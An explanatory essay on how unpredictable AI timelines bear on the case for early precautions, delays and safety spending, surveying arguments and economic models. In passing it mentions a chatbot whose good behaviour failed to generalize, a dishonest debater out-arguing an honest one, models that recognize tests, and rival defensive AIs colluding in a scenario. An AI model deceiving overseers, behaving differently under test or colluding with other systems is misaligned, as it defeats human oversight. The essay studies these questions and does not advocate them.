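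Li and colleagues ask how much uncertainty would remain even with perfect measurements. Their model starts when AI has taken over AI research. Each new idea multiplies the AI's capability, and better AI tends to find the next idea sooner, though each wait is partly random. Suppose every idea doubles capability, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes on average 76% as long as the one before. The average waits then add up to about 19 months, at which point capability in the model becomes infinite. The model would stop being realistic before then, so the date is best read as the end of a very rapid acceleration.

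Even if an observer knew all these numbers exactly, luck would leave a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. The range narrows as the process continues, but only in proportion to the time left, so the top is always 3.3 times the bottom. Once doublings take a month on average, for example, the expected remaining time is about 4 months and the 90% range is about 2 to 7 months.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The waits between ideas must be independent and memoryless, so having already waited three months makes the next idea no more likely to come tomorrow. Ideas must never make the AI worse, and the strength of the feedback must stay constant. The spread in total time also depends heavily on how large the ideas are. If each improves capability by 5% instead of doubling it, long and short waits mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation falls from about 37% of the average total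 time to about 10%. AI research includes both small adjustments and occasional breakthroughs, so the right figure could lie anywhere in between.

Li and colleagues don't present any of these dates as forecasts. They also show that if every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, capability never becomes infinite but still grows extremely fast.

Nobody knows how strong the feedback is, and this adds more uncertainty than luck does. In the smooth version of the model, the time until the explosion is 1 / (εg), where *g* is the current growth rate and ε measures how much the feedback exceeds the strength needed to sustain itself. Using an illustrative range of values based on an earlier estimate, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that the feedback is strong enough. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average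 wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

An observer can learn about the strength of the feedback by watching how quickly improvements arrive, but this takes time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress, with a 5% chance of error either way. If every improvement is a doubling, their formula gives about eight, and by then only about a tenth of the expected time, or roughly two months, is left. If each improvement is 5%, the observer needs about 45, but about 40% of the time remains.

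The ideal observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly how fast earlier ones came, but people outside AI companies see only model releases, benchmark scores and whatever the companies choose to publish.

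## Why unpredictable timing is used as an argument for caution

If even an ideal observer might get only a couple of months' notice of an explosion in AI capability, someone who waits for a clear sign may wait too long. Many people who worry about AI argue that preparation should start now because nobody knows how much time is left. Sceptics see no reason to prepare for something that nobody can date or show to be possible.

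Several people have contributed to the argument for caution. Put together, it has four premises:

1. AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe could arrive within a few years.
2. People will probably not agree on how close such AI is, or whether it is safe, until it is too late to prepare.
3. Some precautions work only if people start them early.
4. The loss would be so large that even a small chance of it justifies some precautions.

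The conclusion is that people should start on those precautions now.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) tries to assume as little as possible. He thinks superintelligence will come eventually, and that a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. In his view, nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, and even slower progress could gradually disempower people. He considers a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade enough to call for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open what the precautions should be.

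Chappell's 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so the chance of catastrophe is smaller. If the technology had a 10% chance of causing catastrophe once it arrived, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

Premise 2 draws most on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. The students didn't want to look panicky, so they tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw that the others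 looked calm too.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects many warning signs from AI but nothing that works like an alarm, because people can always explain an impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked. Some people once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to win the world chess championship. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess didn't require it.

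Even experts may not sense that a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. People outside the leading project have even less to go on, and most of the world learned about atomic bombs from the news about Hiroshima.

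Similarly, someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the roll that ends the game. AI research provides more information than the die rolls do, since METR can measure how models improve, but nobody knows how many more improvements are needed.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are one-sided, because he picked inventions that arrived sooner than experts expected. The computer scientists who predicted in 1972 that human-level machines would arrive within 20 years made the opposite mistake. Together, these cases support the claim that timing is hard to predict, but not the claim that advanced AI will come early.

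His forecast of how people would behave has had mixed results. He thought it might become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away only when the signs were blatant and AGI was very close. People now say so routinely, so either AGI is very close or people stopped being embarrassed to say it sooner than he expected. He was right that disagreement would continue. Kokotajlo and Erdil know the same published results, yet their median dates for full automation of AI research and full automation in general are over a decade apart. Embarrassment can't explain this disagreement, because both state their views openly.

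People also respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A government or company could similarly choose a somewhat arbitrary sign in advance and rehearse its response. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that nobody had convincingly described such a sign, how much time would remain after it, and which work should wait until then. AI companies have since adopted capability thresholds, which are an attempt to define such signs and the responses to them in advance.

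### Disputes that may not be settled in time

Geoffrey Irving argued in TIME for acting before anyone settles the basic questions about AI, and he applies similar reasoning to safety. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained one of those questions and said that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years.

According to Irving, the leading companies all have roughly the same plan. They train models to have good character, use models to help supervise stronger ones, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work, but sees no strong argument that it will keep working once models pass human level, because all the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in many ways.

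One of his examples of what could go wrong is Sparrow, a chatbot Google DeepMind had around 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. But when researchers trained it to write poetry, that good behavior did not carry over, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

The other example comes from experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Pairs of people debated a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know the answer. The researchers hoped the honest debater would have an advantage, because AI systems might then one day expose each other's errors in the same way. But a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The researchers found and fixed several other weaknesses, but could not fix this one.

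Irving recalls that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already sketching their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected good behavior to carry over as models grew, and Irving doubted it. Their dispute has lasted seven or eight years and could easily last another three.

Irving does think research can help, and he co-founded a nonprofit to do it, first called Sequent and now Resolution. In *Sequent*, the June 2026 post that launched the nonprofit, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues write that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence before someone trains a superintelligence. They hope to do better by adding mathematical theory, though they admit that all their projects could fail.

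Other researchers are more optimistic that developers can learn as they go. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. The researcher Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because people can learn from many failures. He thinks that new models require too much capital for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

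If they are right, failures in weaker models provide plenty of warning, and premise 2 is too pessimistic. Sparrow's poems did no lasting harm, and its developers could learn from them. This supports a lower estimate of the risk, though nobody has data showing that failures in systems beyond human level will also be survivable. It is still a poor reason to wait, because developers can learn from failures only if they are already looking for them and have time to fix what they find.

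### A rule for deciding when to act

In an essay for Forethought, Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. He imagines a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. The second is to wait until the uncertainty is gone. With AI, the uncertainty will probably last until the events themselves arrive, when only crude, hasty responses are left.

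A simple rule shows when it makes sense to act without waiting. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that probability the precaution removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is what the precaution costs.

Suppose *p* is 0.1%, as in the example based on Chappell's figure, and that $10 billion spent on safety research and incident reporting would remove 1% of the risk. To keep *L* modest, count only the eight billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, which is much less than the American government uses when it assesses safety rules. The loss is then $8,000 trillion, and the expected benefit is

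0.001 × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion = $80 billion

which is eight times the cost.

Unpredictable timing matters because waiting might be cheaper. Let *q* be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear warning will come early enough for the precaution to work just as well. Someone who waits still gets that share of the benefit, and saves the $10 billion if no warning ever comes. So acting now is better only if, roughly,

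p × r × L × (1 − q) > C

In this example, that means acting now unless the chance of a timely warning is above 87.5%. If people could count on such a warning, they should keep the money until it came. Yudkowsky and Irving in effect argue that *q* is low, while Leike's view suggests that it is fairly high.

### Probabilities with nothing behind them

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work them out from the rules of the game. People forecasting AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

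The result of the example above is just as sensitive to the probability used. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at one in a million. That estimate reduces the benefit from $80 billion to $80 million, so the precaution costs far more than it is worth. The median AI expert's estimate was 0.02%, which makes the benefit $16 billion and the precaution worthwhile.

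Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. They think nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to settle whether one will happen.

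The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction is wrong because forecasts of nuclear war also depend on judgment. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, and they have no precise model of that either.

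The AI Futures Project also draws a comparison with early 2020. On March 3 of that year, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while others relied on the fact that most things usually do not change very quickly. The project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for proof that the virus would spread widely.

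But people had lived through pandemics before, and estimates of the risk from AI vary far more than estimates of the risk of nuclear war. The project concedes that AI is the harder case, although it considers this a difference of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are very weak, but that doesn't make the risk small, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a low estimate.

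The asteroid example supports the case for caution more than it was meant to. Astronomers knew that any impact would come in 2032, so they knew how long they could keep measuring before they had to act. Research might also show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero, but nobody can say whether it will do so before the AI arrives.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Cowen has also argued that uncertainty about AI should make people less worried. He writes that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, and nobody can foresee what AI will do. He sees extinction as one distant possibility among many, so he thinks people should "take the plunge".

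Scott Alexander answers Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be comforted by not knowing what the aliens wanted. Listing a hundred things they might want would not reduce the chance that the aliens kill everyone to 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely.

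Past cases don't settle the matter either, because they suggest very different risks depending on which ones are compared to AI, and that choice needs its own argument. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times that one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

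Alexander puts the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, a figure he says he reached by thinking about the question at length. He is less convincing when he says that a person with no information should give any statement a probability of 50%. Complete ignorance doesn't support 50% any more than it supports zero. His rule treats "true" and "false" as equally likely just because there are two of them, which is close to the mistake he finds in counting scenarios.

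Uncertainty about dates can also be used to argue against acting early. Dangerous AI could come much later than people fear, and precautions designed for today's models might then be useless. Ord also worries that if many years pass without a transformation, the public will stop listening to people who warned about AI.

The usual argument is that preparing ten years too early wastes some effort, while preparing one year too late could allow irreversible harm. This is a good argument for research and for reporting rules, but a weaker one for measures that hold back useful technology. Acting too early on those can also cause large losses, some of them irreversible, such as deaths that a new medicine would have prevented.

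### Would the argument justify fear of anything?

An alien invasion would also be terrible and might come without warning. If high stakes and unpredictable timing were enough to justify urgent precautions, we would also need them against aliens and any technology that someone could imagine going badly wrong.

One reader of Chappell's post made a related objection, putting the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1% and arguing that the last decade had produced only one major new idea in AI, the transformer. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade when AI has just made extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts think that more of the same could soon lead to it. Another reader roughly calculated that if there is a 25% chance of AGI within a century, an even spread gives 2.5% per decade, and argued that even a fifth of that, 0.5%,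 would be worth worrying about.

Chappell's side of this exchange is more convincing. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build very capable AI, and METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading developers, while nobody has seen an alien fleet. But his reply relies on this evidence about AI to separate it from the other fears. Unpredictable timing is a reason not to wait for a warning about a danger that is already credible, but it doesn't make a danger credible.

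### Can people do anything useful this early?

The same reader also doubted that early safety work achieves anything, because nobody can study a technology that does not exist. On this view, researchers end up working on side issues, and governments don't know what to regulate other than all AI research.

Yudkowsky's essay answers the objection that it is too early to work on alignment with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who said it was too early would need a schedule showing when each part of the work had to begin. Yudkowsky suspects that most people who say "later" have no such schedule. In the early days of his research institute, people who planned to donate "next year" would often say the same thing a year later. He suggests that anyone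 who intends to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, and publish it even if it is bad.

This shows that people procrastinate, but not that early work succeeds. Some of the problems Yudkowsky described in 2017 involved AI designs quite unlike today's language models, so the objection was serious at the time. It is much weaker now that researchers can experiment on very capable models, though Irving would add that these are still not the models that worry him most.

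Some preparations also take years, whatever the technology turns out to be. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. If work in the field had started only after a clear warning, governments seeking advisers at that point would have had nobody to hire.

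### Precautions that add to the danger

The rule for precautions assumes that *r* is positive, but some precautions could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a policy has an even chance of cutting the risk by 10% or raising it by 10%. Its expected benefit is zero however large the loss would be, so high stakes are not a reason to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a serious problem with *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many people or organizations can have powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licenses for developers, and bans on releasing models that anyone can download. They expect such limits to fail because the technical knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher.

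They also expect new dangers. If most software relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of it, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone stole or leaked a model. And if only a few companies were at the frontier, only their employees would have the access needed for the best safety research.

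Their alternative is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the harm when something goes wrong. For example, they would rather improve email filters and screen orders for dangerous biological materials than rely on models to refuse harmful requests. They expect the same defenses to help against misaligned AI.

The AI Futures Project doubts that wide availability of AI makes a society quicker to respond. A government that suddenly needed to cut off money to a terrorist group could do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Defensive AI is no help if it is misaligned too. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems meant to guard against each other make a deal instead.

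The project says that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban freely available models while leaving the big companies unregulated. Most real proposals would regulate companies or create treaties between countries. Rules for the biggest companies could reduce both the risk of misalignment and the concentration of power that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, which would remove some of the conflict between addressing the two.

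Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition and more open releases, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. Whether their approach is safer depends on whether misuse by people or loss of control is the bigger danger, and the uncertainty about timing doesn't show which is bigger.

### Precautions both sides accept

Narayanan and Kapoor describe many of their proposals as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens with AI. The AI Futures Project supports several of them:

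- rules that require AI developers to disclose more about their systems
- legal protection for whistleblowers
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- international cooperation

It describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies and 25% opponents. Their agreement with the project on international cooperation may be more limited than it looks, because the project would use that cooperation partly for treaties that restrict AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly oppose.

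Narayanan and Kapoor also want early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and more research on AI risks, including joint work by researchers who disagree. Irving wants governments to strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which each government can do without waiting for the others. None of these measures requires agreement on a date or a probability. Better reporting could also make a timely warning more likely.

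### How far the argument goes toward a halt

Chappell calls for research and unspecified precautions, and in his 2017 essay Yudkowsky calls for work on alignment. Halting AI development is a much larger step, and the rule shows how much more it requires.

Suppose a ten-year halt cost 1% of the world's output each year, or about $12 trillion in total. The table shows the lowest probability of catastrophe at which each measure would be worth its cost, using the same value for the loss as before.

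| Precaution | If it removes 1% of the risk | If it removes 10% | If it removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and reporting, $10 billion | 0.0125% | 0.00125% | 0.00025% |
| Ten-year halt, $12 trillion | 15% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

At Chappell's 1% chance of arrival, with one arrival in ten leading to catastrophe, the research is worth paying for in every column, but the halt isn't worth paying for in any of them. At Irving's 50%, both are worth paying for in every column. The cost of the halt is only an illustration, and the true cost could be far higher. A halt might also just delay the catastrophe by ten years, which would remove little of the risk unless people used the time to make AI safer.

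Narayanan and Kapoor add an objection that does not depend on cost. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Hospitals and courts already apply different standards of evidence for a similar reason. An emergency room will test many patients who turn out to be healthy rather than miss one heart attack, while a criminal court will let some guilty people go rather than convict an innocent one. Funding research is more like ordering a test, and forbidding companies to build something is more like convicting someone.

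The AI Futures Project doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply this principle consistently, since laws against biased AI also limit freedom on the basis of disputed beliefs. The comparison with courts is also imperfect, because the people who would bear the risk from AI have not agreed to it either. But a halt would affect nearly everyone, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence of danger before a halt than before a funding program.

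Irving thinks the evidence is already good enough to justify slowing down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the right time to do so was "now", and that a careful analysis would probably put it in the past. Because superintelligence may be so close, he sees little point in looking for the exact moment. He accepts that stronger models would bring benefits sooner, but thinks people have barely begun to use the models they already have, and that these alone would produce years of economic growth.

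Irving's case for caution rests only partly on the unpredictable date. He also believes that superintelligence will probably arrive within three years and has about an even chance of killing everyone. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could agree with him that no clear warning will come, and fund the research, but still oppose slowing down.

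## Models of delay and of dividing effort over time

A long halt to AI development could cost money, and people would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Economists and philosophers have modeled how much a delay would have to improve safety to justify these losses. Others have asked how people who want to reduce the risk should divide their effort between preparing for advanced AI to arrive early and preparing for it to arrive late.

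### What a year of delay has to achieve

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI will either kill everyone at once or prevent every death from then on, and that only people now alive count. About 0.8% of them would die during a year's delay, so the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to break even.

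More exactly, if the risk is p₀ now and p₁ after a year, the delay breaks even when

p₀ − p₁ = 0.008 × (1 − p₁)

The last factor accounts for the fact that a failed launch would have killed the people who died while waiting anyway. If the risk is around 50%, a year of waiting needs to lower it by only 0.4 percentage points.

On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should oppose any delay, since even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than a year's delay would lose. But someone who puts it at 20% should accept a year's delay if it removes at least a thirtieth of the risk.

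Delay is easier to justify if AI's benefits are smaller. If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by just 0.2 percentage points. The required reduction is the same if AI saves everyone who would have died but gives each of them only ten more years, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If a catastrophe would also destroy a future worth 99 times as much as the lives of everyone alive today, the required cut in risk falls a hundredfold, to 0.008 percentage points. The person who puts the risk at 0.5% should then accept the delay if it removes about a sixtieth of that risk.

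### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His model counts the expected years of life of people who already exist. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, so he sets their yearly risk of death at 2.5%. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives more expected years of life as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

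When people can also choose to wait, the expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. P(t) is the risk of catastrophe at launch, which falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety work advances. The table gives Bostrom's best delays.

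| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, an early launch is usually best because waiting achieves little. A short wait is enough when progress is very fast. The best launch date is latest when progress is between these extremes and the risk is high.

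These delays depend heavily on the 2.5% hazard, which is about three times the share of people who actually die each year. Bostrom gets it by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but most of today's population is young and in little danger of dying soon. To find the best delay for other assumptions, one can solve the model for the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

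where r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The next table starts from a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 18.6% | 8 months |
| A death rate of 0.8% a year before launch | 6.4% | 10.8 years |
| Bostrom's death rate, but success adds only 20 years of life | 6.4% | 10.8 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |

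The second and third rows match by coincidence. The delay in the second row is slightly too long because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it is much closer than eight months to the right answer for existing people. So even someone who ignores future generations can have good reason to wait for years.

Bostrom also tries other preferences. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens many of the best delays. For example, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

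Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI would normally take ten years to build, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months and then by 25% a year for the next year. The best plan in this scenario, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

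The pause in that example cuts the risk by nearly half, more than the ten years before AGI would have. But the burst of progress is an assumption. Irving doubts that present methods will keep working beyond human level, and models that recognize tests may be hard to study even when researchers have the real system. A developer also has to be willing to pause when deploying the system would be most valuable. Anyone who doubts that a developer would do so has a reason to want more safety work done before AGI exists.

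### Whose interests count

Bostrom says the model doesn't support any particular policy, and that he wouldn't endorse its ethical starting point as the whole truth. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still thought he gave that starting point too much weight. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about more than their own years of life, since they also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out. That answers the point about children but not the one about the world ending, which he left for a separate analysis.

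Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third worried that AI could do something worse than kill people, such as leave most of them in permanent servitude. The model doesn't include such an outcome, and adding it would favor waiting.

Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's model, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. Not everyone agrees that an early launch is in their interest. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

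### Income, longer lives and spending on safety

In the simpler model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. In this model, continuing is worthwhile until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption.

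As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How long to keep using the AI depends on how quickly this happens, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, it is worth using the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is worth using it for only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once in both cases.

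In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, when the AI is launched. With γ at 2, it is worth accepting a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth a year. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, raises the limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances that lengthen lives, because longer lives offset the risk of death directly, whereas extra income is worth less to people the richer they are.

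Jones also finds that discounting the future less can make people accept more risk. If AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. Without the medical benefit, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%.

The 91% figure has little bearing on delay, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people can wait ten years for a safer system, later generations still get nearly all the benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety is improving. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing for safety work. He also allows for economic growth from sources other than AI, and shows that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

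Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that people will build the AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low figures of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

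His full calculation gives a much higher figure. In the main case, the risk is 1% over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the danger is 20 years away, the share falls to 10.2% a year, because there is more time to spend. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the share to 29.5%.

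For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, and nobody knows how to spend that much usefully on AI safety. When Jones varies the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. It would also be zero in the main case if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. These results make a good case for spending far more if useful projects exist, but they can't show that such projects exist.

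None of the main results depends on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think governments should rely on this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They warn that arguments based on the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot ask for.

### Does delay lower the risk or only postpone it?

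Suppose an AI launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and other causes, such as engineered diseases, add a risk of 0.1% a year. If people delay the launch for ten years but learn nothing about safety, the total risk, including the launch, rises to 20.8%. If safety work during the delay lowers the launch risk by 5% of its current level each year, the total falls to about 13%.

A ten-year delay has some value even without progress on safety, because people live for another ten years before facing the danger. It also lowers the probability of catastrophe in a forecast that ends in 2036, but not in a forecast with no end date.

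In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that accumulate while people wait. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as that year's other risks would add. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also notes that selfish people should accept more risk, so better safety methods might lead them to launch earlier rather than more safely.

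A pause could also increase the danger. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. For example, AI development might move into secret or military programs. If computers and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless might make people less willing to accept one later. A well-designed agreement could avoid some of these problems, but Bostrom worries that strict worldwide enforcement might make a temporary pause permanent.

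### The time of perils

Whether lowering the risk from AI protects a long future depends on later dangers. Many people who emphasize the importance of future generations believe humanity is in a *time of perils*, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is unusually high but will later fall to a very low level. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version, humanity is advanced enough to build very dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth might then reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

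Thorstad argues that this belief is the main support for claims that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises the expectation to five, a gain of one century. The gain is the same for a constant risk of 1% or 50% per century. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, likewise presents a simple model in which reducing the risk has large but not overwhelming value.

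The result is very different if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Humanity can then expect to survive 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 200. People who think that the present risk is high and the future is enormously valuable therefore need to explain why the risk will fall so far.

Thorstad considers the usual explanations too weak to support such a steep fall. Richer societies may want more safety, but new technology could create dangers faster than they can pay to reduce them. Settling other planets might protect people from a disease but would help much less against a hostile superintelligence.

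AI itself could cause the risk to fall. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and defend against new weapons. If it did this well enough, surviving the arrival of AI would protect a very long future. But this is another prediction about a system that doesn't exist, and a world with several rival superintelligences might stay dangerous.

Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for a very long delay for the sake of distant generations. It doesn't affect Jones's estimates of what people should spend to protect themselves, or the break-even calculation for people now alive, because a catastrophe would kill them whether or not later centuries are safe.

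### Research now or preparation for later

A delay is more useful if people have already prepared to use it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers which work should come first. His main reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, meaning that when a danger is far away, researchers may choose the wrong problem or spend years on something that better tools will later make easy. He thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

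Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Changing a field's direction is easier before many people have committed to the wrong one, and people trained early have more years to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, so adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start.

Ord relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey and expected most of the danger from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore suggested focusing more on growth and direction-setting for about a decade, and on direct research after that. That decade is over, and his own median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so by the same reasoning direct research should get a larger share of effort today.

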